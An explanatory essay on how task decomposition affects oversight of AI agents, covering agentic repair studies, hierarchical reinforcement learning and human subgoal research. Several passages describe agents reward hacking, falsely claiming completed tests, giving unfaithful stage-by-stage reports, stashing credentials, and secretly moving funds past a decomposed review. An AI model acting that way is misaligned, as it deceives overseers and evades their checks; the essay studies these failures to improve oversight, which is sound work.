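# Whose task decomposition should oversight use, the human's or the agent's?

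## The question, and what a subtask boundary is

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller tasks, called subtasks, with a rule for combining their results. Offices, factories and software teams work this way, and so do many AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long jobs by running programs, editing files and reading the results. A person who cannot follow a whole job may still be able to check its parts. But a person and an agent may divide the same job at different points. A checker can review the parts that people understand or the parts in which the agent actually works, and the choice affects which faults the checker is likely to find.

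For example, a retailer might have a data pipeline, a chain of programs that runs every night. It loads the day's orders, matches them with refunds, converts currencies and writes revenue totals to a page that the finance staff read. One morning the totals are about four per cent too high, and someone asks an agent to repair the pipeline.

A manager would divide the repair into four subtasks: find the fault, fix it, test the fix, and report. Each has its own product (a diagnosis, some changed code, a test result, a note), and nobody starts the fix until the diagnosis is finished.

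An agent left to itself may do the whole task in one long loop. It counts rows before and after the refunds step, sees extra ones, deletes the duplicates to find out what happens, and reruns the job. The total falls too far. It reverses the edit, changes the column the program uses to match orders to refunds, and runs the job again. After forty such steps, the total agrees with the finance department's figure. It is hard to say which of those steps were "finding the fault". The first deletion changed the code, but the agent made it to diagnose the problem, and the last test run confirmed both the diagnosis and the repair.

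Agents that repair software do work somewhat like this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, studied 4,000 attempts by two agent programs, each running on four different language models, to fix reported faults in open-source code. They labelled every action as locating, patching or validating and merged neighbouring actions with the same label into one phase. Because the same test command can be used for locating or validating, they adopted a convention that a test run counts as locating if the agent has not yet edited the program and as validating if it has. A repair in the manager's order would have three phases, but the average was 8.39, and the longest runs changed phase far more often. Successful repairs of easy faults did often follow the order of locate, patch, validate, so the manager's division fits some jobs better than others.

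### Boundaries and who draws them

A subtask boundary is the point where one subtask ends and another begins. It includes what information passes to the next subtask and what counts as done. In the manager's version of the repair, the diagnosis ("duplicate rows enter at the refunds step") passes from finding the cause to fixing it, and finding counts as done when someone can reproduce the extra four per cent from that cause. If only that sentence is passed on, whoever writes the fix will not know that the agent considered and dropped two other explanations. The boundaries could change a good deal even if the four subtasks kept their names.

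The combining rule in this example is simply that each result feeds the next subtask. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a more explicit rule, used by an agent system for long everyday requests. The system splits a request into an ordered list of subtasks and keeps the original request as the overall aim. Later subtasks receive the accumulated state of the job but not the full record of earlier actions. At the end, a separate component assembles the answers into one product.

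A decomposition is human-drawn if a person chose it, and agent-drawn if the AI system chose or learned it. Software repair uses both kinds. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compares agents that follow a predefined workflow, often with a step for reproducing the fault, with "open-process" agents that choose their own steps. With one exception, the open-process agents wrote a test to reproduce the fault in fewer than 80% of tasks, and in the rest they might go straight to a patch.

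### What an overseer is looking for

An overseer is the person, or the system acting for a person, who checks an agent's work. The overseer looks for both honest mistakes and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the agent's principals (the people it works for) want, whether or not the agent intends it. In the pipeline, the agent might rewrite the test to accept the wrong total, multiply every total by 0.96, or report that it ran the full test after checking only one day. The first two are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what people wanted the measure to capture.

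Such behaviour is common enough to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The paper focuses less on these cases, many of which are still easy to catch, than on harder work on which a reviewer's own judgement is unreliable.

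Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that a person cannot judge unaided. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human attention and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The pipeline repair fits the 2016 definition, because an engineer could read all forty steps of one repair but could not do so for two hundred repairs a day. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses a scalable-oversight protocol in production.

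### Three places to impose a boundary

An agent may not follow a division into subtasks just because its instructions contain one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a repair agent, most of them with some version of a four-part plan in the agent's instructions: navigate the code, reproduce the fault, patch it, validate the patch. Nothing enforced the plan. One model tended to skip reproduction on easier problems, and two others often tried to reproduce the fault before navigating the code. The standard plan still raised success rates. None of the four models was a leading one by 2026, and stronger models may comply better, but instructions alone don't guarantee compliance.

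An overseer who wants more than that can tie the boundary to what the agent may do, what it is rewarded for, or what it reports.

Limits on action are the most direct. While searching for the fault, the pipeline agent could have read-only access to files, gaining write access only after someone accepts the diagnosis. The monitor that Liu, Chen and colleagues built similarly blocks an agent from submitting a patch it hasn't validated and returns the run to the previous step. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the same idea to subagents, which are AI agents that receive one part of a task from another agent or from a fixed design. A subagent should get only the permissions its part requires. Limits that rely on human approval can become less effective over time. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research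 Priorities*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users grow so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without looking.

Boundaries in the reward take effect during training. A trainer can score only the final total, or score the diagnosis, the fix and the test separately. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from such scores, a programmer can also supply ready-made multi-step actions, known as options. Separate scores can teach an agent to work in recognisable stages, but they do not prevent it from working differently later. Each score also gives the agent another measure to exploit. If human raters score the diagnosis, training favours diagnoses that persuade them, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

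The remaining option is to leave the agent's actions and training alone and require it to report its work under the manager's four headings. This is easy to implement and gives the overseer something short to read, but it is also the easiest boundary to appear to satisfy, because an agent can finish its forty-step loop and then describe it as four orderly stages. Neither a readable report nor a restriction on file access establishes that the account is faithful, meaning that the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer. An argument for one kind of boundary therefore needs further support before it applies to the other two.

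### Two hypotheses

One argument for human-drawn boundaries is that small parts are easier to check. A reviewer who could not untangle forty steps can compare one diagnosis with the data. Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands off a subtask only if someone can verify its result, and otherwise keeps splitting it until every piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The introductory course text *AGISF Week 4* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers and astronomers trusted to work as a whole because they understood its plan and modules well.

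Boundaries can also help to locate a fault. If the repaired pipeline still gives a wrong total, the overseer can check what crossed each boundary and find the first place where it was wrong. Boundaries can also interrupt a long scheme. Suppose that, early in the repair, the agent stored a password for the payments database to use much later. If each subtask begins with fresh permissions and receives only specified information, the agent has to carry the password through several handovers, and each is a chance to stop it. This benefit depends on real limits to action and information, which four headings in a report would not provide.

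The opposing hypothesis is that human-drawn boundaries can hide the behaviour an overseer wants to find, because a part may pass its own test and still harm the whole. Suppose the agent's fix deletes any order that matches another in customer, price and minute. The test compares one day's total with the finance department's figure, and it passes. The diagnosis, the fix and the test each look complete, but the pipeline will delete real orders on the first busy sale day.

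The fault can also lie in how the subtasks' results combine. Suppose instead that every order appears twice. One subagent removes the duplicates when the pipeline loads the orders, and another, responsible for the totals, halves them. Each change would be correct on its own, but together they make the pipeline report half the true revenue. Bowkis and colleagues describe a subtler version in AI safety research. Ten papers may each give sound evidence that a new model is safe but all rest on the same assumption. A reviewer who finds no error in any of them but treats them as independent will be far too confident.

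The subtasks an agent reports may also differ from the ones it carried out. If the agent found its fix by trial and error and wrote the diagnosis afterwards, a reviewer who approves the diagnosis has checked a text that had no effect on the fix.

An agent's division of a task can also leave out important questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test case in which an agent secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. An AI system split the review of that case into 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, answered all of them with high confidence, and passed none to a person. The review missed the misconduct because none of the subtasks was to check whether the agent was acting suspiciously. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) adds that opaque coordination among subagents can make failures harder to audit.

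Both hypotheses can be true of the same repair. They conflict over how much of the danger is in parts that a person can judge, and how much is in the combining rule or in a mismatch between the stated division and the real one. Even the first of these amounts is unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues hold that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each subtask more accurately than the main task, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of difficult alignment research.

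### An early proposal and its doubt

Critch and Krueger (2020) expressed both hope and doubt about human-readable parts in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda of twenty-nine research directions. One direction concerns hierarchies of AI systems that report to one another and to people, much as staff do in a company. The chief executive of a large firm cannot follow thousands of employees, so she meets a few managers, who summarise the work at her level of understanding, and she can ask for details from further down. Critch and Krueger suggested that AI systems could act as the middle managers.

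Hierarchical reporting is attractive partly because each level multiplies the number of workers covered. If every overseer can follow ten reports, three levels cover a thousand workers. As a first experiment, Critch and Krueger proposed letting the learning process determine which features a subagent passes to the level above, then requiring that people be able to read the result. Human feedback and automatic language parsers would encourage readability.

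They recognised that a readable report might still be false, and wrote that it was "unclear how to ensure such reports would reflect reality" rather than offer "rationalizations". They gave a reason for this worry in a neighbouring part of the agenda, on communication between machines. A designer who optimises too hard for people's satisfaction with a message, rather than for how accurate their understanding of it is, may accidentally deceive them. Messages might even carry information in a form that human readers cannot see.

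Critch and Krueger pointed to hierarchical reinforcement learning as existing work to build on. Researchers in that field had been dividing a single learner's task into levels since the early 1990s, and some already treated the levels as separate agents.

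## Subtasks written by a programmer: the taxi and the two-room maze

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a programmer usually writes the subtasks and an algorithm learns how to carry them out. The whole task has a numerical score, so anyone can calculate how much a particular division into subtasks lowers the score. The standard examples are small grids in which we can trace exactly where a loss comes from, though its size doesn't predict how large the loss would be for software agents.

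### Options

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, often with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state.

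Planning one step at a time is slow when the goal is far away. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) therefore added multi-step options to the model. An option has a starting set (the states in which the agent may begin it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. For example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

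If the agent chooses only among options and carries each one through to its end, it faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which a single choice can take a variable number of steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that this holds for any Markov decision process and any set of options. Suppose an option *o*, begun in state *s*, collects reward *r* over *k* steps and ends in state *s′*. Its value is then

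$$Q(s,o) = E\left[\,r + \gamma^k V(s')\,\right]$$

where *E* means the average over what might happen and *V* is the value of the state in which the option ends. A planner needs the expected reward along the way and the likely time and place of stopping. It can ignore everything else that happens inside the option.

Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that each lead from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. With single-step actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one square per round of planning. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, they covered the whole grid in two rounds. But when Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, they had to put the single-step actions back, because every hallway option ended in a hallway and a planner with only those options could never completely solve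 the task.

### The taxi

In the simplest use of options, the programmer supplies a complete policy for each one. In MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich introduced in 1998, the algorithm learns the policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) defines a subtask by a stopping test, a set of allowed actions (which may include other subtasks) and a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward is an extra score that the programmer gives to the states where the subtask can end, to mark some endings as better than others. It affects how the algorithm learns the subtask but is not part of the real reward.

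His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. Every action subtracts 1 point from the score, a delivery adds 20, and an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger subtracts a further 10. The programmer divides the whole task, Root, into Get and Put. Both use a shared subtask, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given marked square. While Navigate is running, the taxi may only move north, south, east or west, so it cannot try to pick anyone up on the way.

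Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pickup point. The best policy takes one move, one pickup, seven more moves and one putdown. That is ten actions at a cost of 10, followed by the 20 for delivery, so the starting state has a value of 10. MAXQ splits this value along the subtask boundaries:

$$10 = -1 + 0 - 1 + 12$$

The first −1 is the score for the move north. The 0 is the score for the rest of Navigate after that move, since the taxi has arrived. The next −1 is the score for the rest of Get after Navigate, which is the pickup. The 12 is the score for the rest of Root after Get: seven moves and a putdown, then the 20 points. Dietterich calls each of these remaining scores a completion value, and he proved that such a sum can represent the value of any policy that respects the subtasks. The sum lets a reader see how much of the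 expected score depends on each part of the job.

The division also speeds up learning, mostly because each subtask can leave out part of the state. Navigate, for example, can ignore whether the taxi has a passenger. An ordinary learning algorithm without subtasks has to store 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask tracks the whole state, but only 632 if each subtask drops what is irrelevant to it. In Dietterich's experiments on a harder version of the taxi problem, MAXQ with these omissions reached the best score its subtasks allowed after about 40,000 steps. The ordinary algorithm took roughly twice as long to reach that score, but it could then keep improving.

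Leaving a variable out of a subtask can cause trouble even when the variable seems irrelevant. Dietterich considers a taxi with a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running dry. Fuel should have no bearing on which way to steer, but the tank runs dry while the taxi is driving, so if Navigate omits the fuel level, the algorithm cannot consistently predict the penalty there. His remedy is for the programmer to assign that penalty by hand to Root, where the choice between refuelling and fetching the passenger belongs. A programmer can do this only for a harm that someone has thought of in advance.

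### The two-room maze

The best overall policy may not fit a given set of subtasks, so Dietterich distinguishes two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward among all policies that respect the subtasks. A recursively optimal policy solves each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of its child subtasks, even if this lowers the reward for the whole task. MAXQ's learning algorithm is designed to find only a recursively optimal policy.

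He shows the difference with a robot that starts in the left room of a maze and must reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and every move earns a reward of -1. Two exits, one upper and one lower, join the rooms. The programmer writes two subtasks: Exit, which stops when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal, which stops at the goal. Both exits get a pseudo-reward of 0, so the best policy for Exit is to take the nearer one.

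The rest of the task is worth −2 from the upper exit and −6 from the lower exit. The sums below are for a robot one step from the lower exit and three steps from the upper.

| Route | Reward during Exit | Reward during GotoGoal | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower exit | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Upper exit | −3 | −2 | −5 |

Within the Exit subtask, the lower route scores −1 and the other route −3, so the robot takes the lower route and ends with a total of −7 when it could have had −5. More training will not help, because Dietterich proved that the algorithm converges to this kind of policy.

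The robot does what the programmer asked and deceives no one. Exit passes its test on every run, and GotoGoal follows the shortest path from wherever it starts, so an overseer who checked the subtasks one at a time would find nothing to correct. The total of −7 would reveal the fault only to an overseer who already knew that −5 was possible.

The boundary is also in a sensible place, since every route to the goal has to leave the left room and even the best possible policy fits the two subtasks. The fault is in the programmer's measure of completion, which rates two different endings as equally good.

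Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower one fix this. Exit's own measure then gives −3 − 2 = −5 for the upper route and −1 − 6 = −7 for the lower, which are the true totals, so the robot heads for the upper exit. But these pseudo-rewards are the values of the rest of the task, so the programmer must already know how well the robot can do in the right-hand room from each exit. In a maze this means counting squares, but in the pipeline repair it would mean knowing how much trouble each acceptable diagnosis will cause for whoever writes the fix.

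Giving the parent task better information does not solve the problem by itself. Dietterich found that simply adding in pseudo-rewards would "contaminate" the value estimates, so his algorithm keeps two sets of completion values. One includes the pseudo-rewards and guides choices inside the subtask, and the other leaves them out and goes to the parent. Root therefore has the correct estimate of −7 in the unrepaired maze, but it cannot act on it because its only instruction in the left room is Exit, with no way to specify a door. The programmer could write several versions of Exit with different pseudo-rewards and let the algorithm choose among them, which works if there are only a few plausible versions.

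Another approach is to learn the exit values. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that guesses the exit values, solves all the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the newly computed values, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the whole problem once without them. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) have the parent pass the exit values down when it calls a subtask. They tested this on a taxi that serves a series of passengers, some more generous than others. A recursively optimal learner accepted slightly too many generous passengers bound for remote places, because its measure ignored where the taxi would be when it needed its next fare.

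These remedies give up some of the subtask's convenience. Dietterich describes the stopping test and the pseudo-reward as a "barrier" that keeps information about the value of the rest of the task out of the subtask. The barrier lets a programmer reuse one Exit policy wherever the goal is, and lets the algorithm learn Exit from the robot's location alone. It would also make checking easier, since a reviewer could judge Exit from a plan of one room. If the robot must choose the exit that suits the goal, both the algorithm and the reviewer need to know something about the other room. Marthi and colleagues reduce this trade-off by showing that, in many cases, a subtask needs exit values only for the variables that it can affect and that matter to its parent. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when deciding whether to turn left.

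### A robot that never arrives

A badly written stopping test can cause a worse failure, an endless loop. Suppose the robot in the maze can also move west, and the programmer defines the right-hand subtask to succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it resembles the one for the left-hand room. But from all but a few squares near the goal, a door is now closer than the goal. The robot therefore moves back and forth between the rooms forever, succeeding at every subtask while its score for the whole task falls without limit.

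The fix is to count only the goal as success in the right-hand room. It is easy to find because the maze has only two rooms, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks. He found a similar one in a larger maze of hallways and intersections. The subtask for leaving a hallway had to require the robot to exit at a different intersection from the one where it started. Without that condition, the algorithm would always have the robot take one step back, because that is a much easier way to leave.

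An overseer who saw only a list of completed subtasks would see steady progress in both cases. The overseer could detect the loop between the rooms by counting how often each subtask runs, but couldn't use those counts to detect a robot that takes the wrong exit once and arrives two points worse off.

### Potential-based shaping

Loops also appear when a trainer adds subgoal rewards to the score for the whole task (reward shaping). Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a learner that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 on a simulated bicycle, which ended up riding in circles.

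Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules this out. The trainer first assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* must then be

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With this form of reward, the best policy for the shaped task is also the best policy for the original one. If the trainer assumes nothing more about the task, no other form can guarantee this. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies when the task is known.)

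The two-room maze shows why it works. Suppose γ = 1 and every square has a potential of 10 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left-hand room. The robot earns 10 for crossing into the right-hand room and loses 10 for crossing back, so a full loop earns no extra reward and the robot still loses a point per move. With a flat bonus of 10 for each entry and no penalty for leaving, the robot would make a net gain from any loop of fewer than ten moves.

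The condition has a gap where a task can end in more than one place. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over a run of *N* steps. Nearly all of them cancel, which leaves

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where *U* is the original discounted total, *s*₀ the first state and *s*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, the last. The potential of the first state cannot change the agent's preferences, because no action affects it. The potential of the last state can, because the agent's actions determine where the run ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped reward favours the worthless one. The guarantee returns if the trainer sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

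Exit is a small task with two end states, so the same formula explains the repair of the maze. The pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 work like unequal potentials at the end of a run. They change which door is best for the subtask, which the programmer wants here because the original measure was wrong.

A trainer can use potential-based rewards to help an agent find a good policy sooner, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that these rewards create no new incentive to cheat. But the same theorem implies that they cannot make it optimal to work in stages defined by a human if another way of working scores better. A trainer who wants those stages in order to check the agent's work must either restrict the agent's actions or use a reward that changes the best policy, and then find out what else that reward has changed.

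### Interrupting a subtask

So far the agent has had to finish each subtask it begins, but Sutton and colleagues also considered letting it stop early. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They proved that the resulting policy is never worse than the original, and is strictly better from any state where there is some chance of a worthwhile interruption. This takes no further planning, because the agent already has both values.

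In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space with seven landmarks, using options that each lead straight to one landmark. If it must finish each option before starting another, its best route takes 600 steps. When it can interrupt an option, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. In another example, an agent pushes a weight along a line from position 0 to position 2. One option brings the weight to rest at 1, and another brings it to rest at 2. If the agent finishes the first option, it has to brake to a near standstill halfway, and the trip takes over 200 steps. The trip takes 121 steps when the agent can interrupt that option.

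Dietterich obtained similar gains by letting MAXQ choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every action, which he calls non-hierarchical execution. He tested it on a taxi task with a "fickle" passenger, who changes destination with probability 0.3 just after the taxi sets off. A taxi that must drive to the old destination before it can reconsider is slow to respond. With non-hierarchical execution, the taxi reached the best possible score. In a navigation maze that Leslie Kaelbling devised in 1993, the same change shortened trips by only about one move on average, and they still took about one move more than under the best policy.

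In these experiments the subtasks are useful for learning and planning even if the agent never finishes one, but they are much less useful to an overseer. Dietterich notes that the agent in Kaelbling's maze aims for a sequence of landmarks but typically does not visit many of them. An inspector waiting at a skipped landmark would miss the agent, and a rule such as "check the work when this subtask is complete" might never apply. The overseer could still record which subtask the agent is pursuing, but could no longer infer from it where the agent will stop or what it will have finished by then. Similarly, a repair agent that abandons its diagnosis as soon as it finds a promising patch may well be faster, but it leaves no completed diagnosis to review.

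This weakens one of the attractions of hierarchical methods. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) suggest that people could follow and correct a robot more easily through steps such as "reach the stairs" than through the forces at its joints. They also warn that a poorly matched decomposition can slow learning or lead to worse policies, which is one reason researchers also have algorithms learn options. In the landmark example, keeping the readable steps intact by requiring the agent to reach every landmark it sets out for makes the journey about 27% longer than letting it cut corners. An overseer might accept the longer journey for an agent whose work needs close checking, but would then have to forbid the agent from interrupting its steps, since an agent that maximises its score will do so if allowed.

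## Where people and planning algorithms place subgoals on the same map

The programmers of the taxi and the maze robot chose subtasks that seemed natural to them. Cognitive scientists have studied why some subtasks seem natural to people, and their models also predict which ones would suit a machine. Their studies mostly use maps, where each subtask is to reach a subgoal, a place to aim for on the way to the destination.

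*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. Its example is a walk from work to the post office, a trip you rarely make. You could work out an efficient route from scratch, or head for a café you already know how to reach and plan the rest from there. The route through the café may be a little longer, but it takes less thought.

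### The cost of planning

Their model has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm looks for a route π from a place *s* to a subgoal *z*. The route scores −|π|, where |π| is its length, and the algorithm's running time *t* also counts against it. Because some algorithms involve chance, the model takes the average, *E*, over the routes and running times that the algorithm might produce:

$$R(s,z) = -E\big[\,|\pi| + t\,\big]$$

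The middle level strings subgoals together. Given a set *Z* of subgoals and a final goal *g*, the planner picks whichever next stop gives the best total:

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \big\{ R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z) \big\}$$

The goal is always among the choices, so the planner can go straight there. The top level chooses *Z* itself. One set of subgoals has to serve for every trip, so its value is an average over starting places *s*₀ and goals, weighted by how often each trip comes up:

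$$V(Z) = \sum_{s_0,g} p(s_0,g)\,V_Z^g(s_0)$$

The best decomposition is the set of subgoals with the highest value. It depends on the map and the usual trips, and also on the search algorithm, because algorithms differ in running time.

Suppose the goal is ten moves away on an open grid. Breadth-first search examines every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. There are 2*d*² + 2*d* + 1 squares within *d* moves, so the search covers about 221. If the planner searches for the midpoint and then for the goal from there, the two searches cover about 61 squares each, or 122 in total. The route is ten moves long either way. With one point subtracted for each move and each square searched, the midpoint improves the score from about −231 to −132.

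A subgoal can save enough searching to justify a detour. A subgoal one square to the side of the midpoint of a straight route is six moves from each end. Going through it takes twelve moves and about 170 squares of searching, for a score of −182, which is better than the −231 for going straight to the goal. But suppose each square searched lowers a second planner's score by only a hundredth as much. That planner scores −12.2 by going straight and −13.7 by taking the detour, so it should ignore the subgoal, even though both planners have the same map and destination and prefer short routes.

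Other algorithms don't benefit from the midpoint. A random walk moves to a random neighbouring square until it reaches the goal, and a subgoal usually makes it slower, because the walk could have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. In the preprint of the same study, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) note that a subgoal can never shorten a random walk, and leaves its average length unchanged only if every route passes through that place. On a two-by-two grid, for instance, a random walk takes four moves on average to reach the opposite corner. If it must first visit a particular one of the other two corners, it takes six on average, three to reach that corner and three more to reach the goal.

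Correa and colleagues also compared search algorithms on all 11,117 possible maps of eight connected places. One was iterative deepening, which tries all routes up to one move long, then starts again with routes up to two moves, and so on. The best subgoals for iterative deepening tended to be places that lie on many shortest routes. For a random walk, they tended to be the places with the most neighbours. The best subgoals for breadth-first search did not closely match either pattern. The best decomposition of a map therefore depends on how the planner searches.

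### Other explanations of human subgoals

Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between pairs of places. It is the fraction of the shortest routes between two places that pass through the given place, averaged over all pairs. In a row of five squares, the middle square is on eight of the ten shortest routes and each end square is on four, counting routes that begin or end at the square. A doorway between two rooms that each contain many places scores highly because every route from one room to the other passes through it.

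Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, start from reuse instead of search time. They divide a map into regions and give an agent a ready-made routine for each way out of a region. The best division gives the shortest description of all the optimal routes, which happens when many routes share a few routines. They prove that this division also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts an agent needs to find a solution by trial and error. In their simulation of a building with several rooms, an agent with routines for reaching the doorways learned faster than one with no routines, while one with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

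They also tested forty people, who learned the layout of a ten-place town by memorising which places were neighbours, without seeing a map. The participants then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, they chose one of the two places that joined the halves of the town 4.4 times as often as they chose the other places.

In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) suggest that people infer a hidden structure of clusters joined by bridges. People can then plan a trip between clusters first and fill in the steps within each cluster as they go. They estimate that a planner with nine levels of hierarchy could begin a trip across a billion places while keeping only about 19 items in working memory. In this model, the planner remembers only one bridge between each pair of clusters,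 so it may miss a shortcut.

Tomov and colleagues found that the grouping also depends on what people use the map for. Their participants grouped places according to the trips they had practised, even when the connections on the map gave no reason to form groups. The groups helped participants on some new trips and hindered them on others. Two people who know the same map equally well may therefore divide it differently, which complicates any comparison between "the human decomposition" and an agent's.

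### What 806 people chose

On a map with an obvious doorway, most of these theories predict the same subgoal. Correa and colleagues therefore drew 30 maps at random from the 1,676 that suited their experiment. They preregistered their main analysis. Of the 952 participants who finished, they kept the data of the 806 who had navigated efficiently enough.

Each participant learned one map of eight places. The screen showed the places as icons in a circle, in random order, so that distance on the screen did not reveal distance on the map. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place. They made 30 trips of two or more steps, alternating with 30 one-step trips. The one-step trips evened out how often participants visited each place, which let the researchers tell useful subgoals from places that were merely familiar.

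The researchers then asked about subgoals in three ways. For each of ten trips, participants chose a location they would visit along the way and, in a separate question, the location they would set as a subgoal, or the goal itself if they would set none. The third question asked them to choose one place for instant teleportation if they were to do the task again. Answers to the first two questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), while the teleportation answers correlated less strongly with them (0.58).

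The table gives a likelihood-ratio statistic for how much better each account predicts the answers than random choice does. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but they are only comparable within a column.

| Account | Place along the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
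| Shortest description (Solway) | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Clusters and bridges (Tomov) | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| How often the person visited the place | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Splitting the map in two (QCut) | 1,236 | 1,504 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality fits people's answers best on all three questions, followed by planning cost with iterative deepening. Because the two make similar predictions, Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce planning. It is still unclear how people estimate betweenness, since calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

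The lower scores of the two rival theories are harder to interpret because both theories divide a map into regions, and Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn a region into a choice of one place. A different conversion might have given a better fit. The experiment also can't show which search algorithm people use, because most of their planning happens in their heads.

Participants' stated subgoals were only loosely related to the routes they had taken. When participants had taken one of several equally short routes, it agreed with the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance, a small but statistically reliable difference. The questions came minutes after the trips, which probably weakened the link. Even so, a person's account of how they divide a task is an imperfect guide to how they carried it out, and the same caution applies to an agent's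 account.

### Options that agents learn for themselves

If a programmer doesn't supply the subtasks, an agent can learn its own options, including when each one should stop. Bacon, Harb and Precup gave a general method for this in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The agent adjusts its options in small steps that raise its expected reward. Harb and colleagues explain in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) that the rule for stopping has the same form as a rule for interrupting options. Training makes the current option less likely to stop if it is worth more than the alternatives, and more likely to stop otherwise.

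This rule tends to shorten the options it trains, and training can raise the chance of stopping until every option lasts a single step. This happens because the best available option is always worth at least as much as the one in progress, so an agent that chooses well never loses by stopping to choose again. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes the problem to the fact that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so reward alone gives the agent no lasting reason to keep longer options.

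Harb and colleagues' remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before the agent switches. The designer sets this margin, and a larger one produces longer subtasks. But with a single task, penalizing each decision can produce the opposite trivial result. Wan and Sutton (2022) point out in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* that the best option is then one that solves the whole task, because the agent chooses only once.

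They avoid this by training on many tasks with only a few options, so that each option has to be useful for several tasks. Their test used the familiar grid of four rooms, with 20 training goals, two learnable options and four single-step moves. The penalty was 1 point for each move and 1.2 points for each decision (0.2 for each of the six available choices), so taking an extra step to avoid a decision reduced the total penalty.

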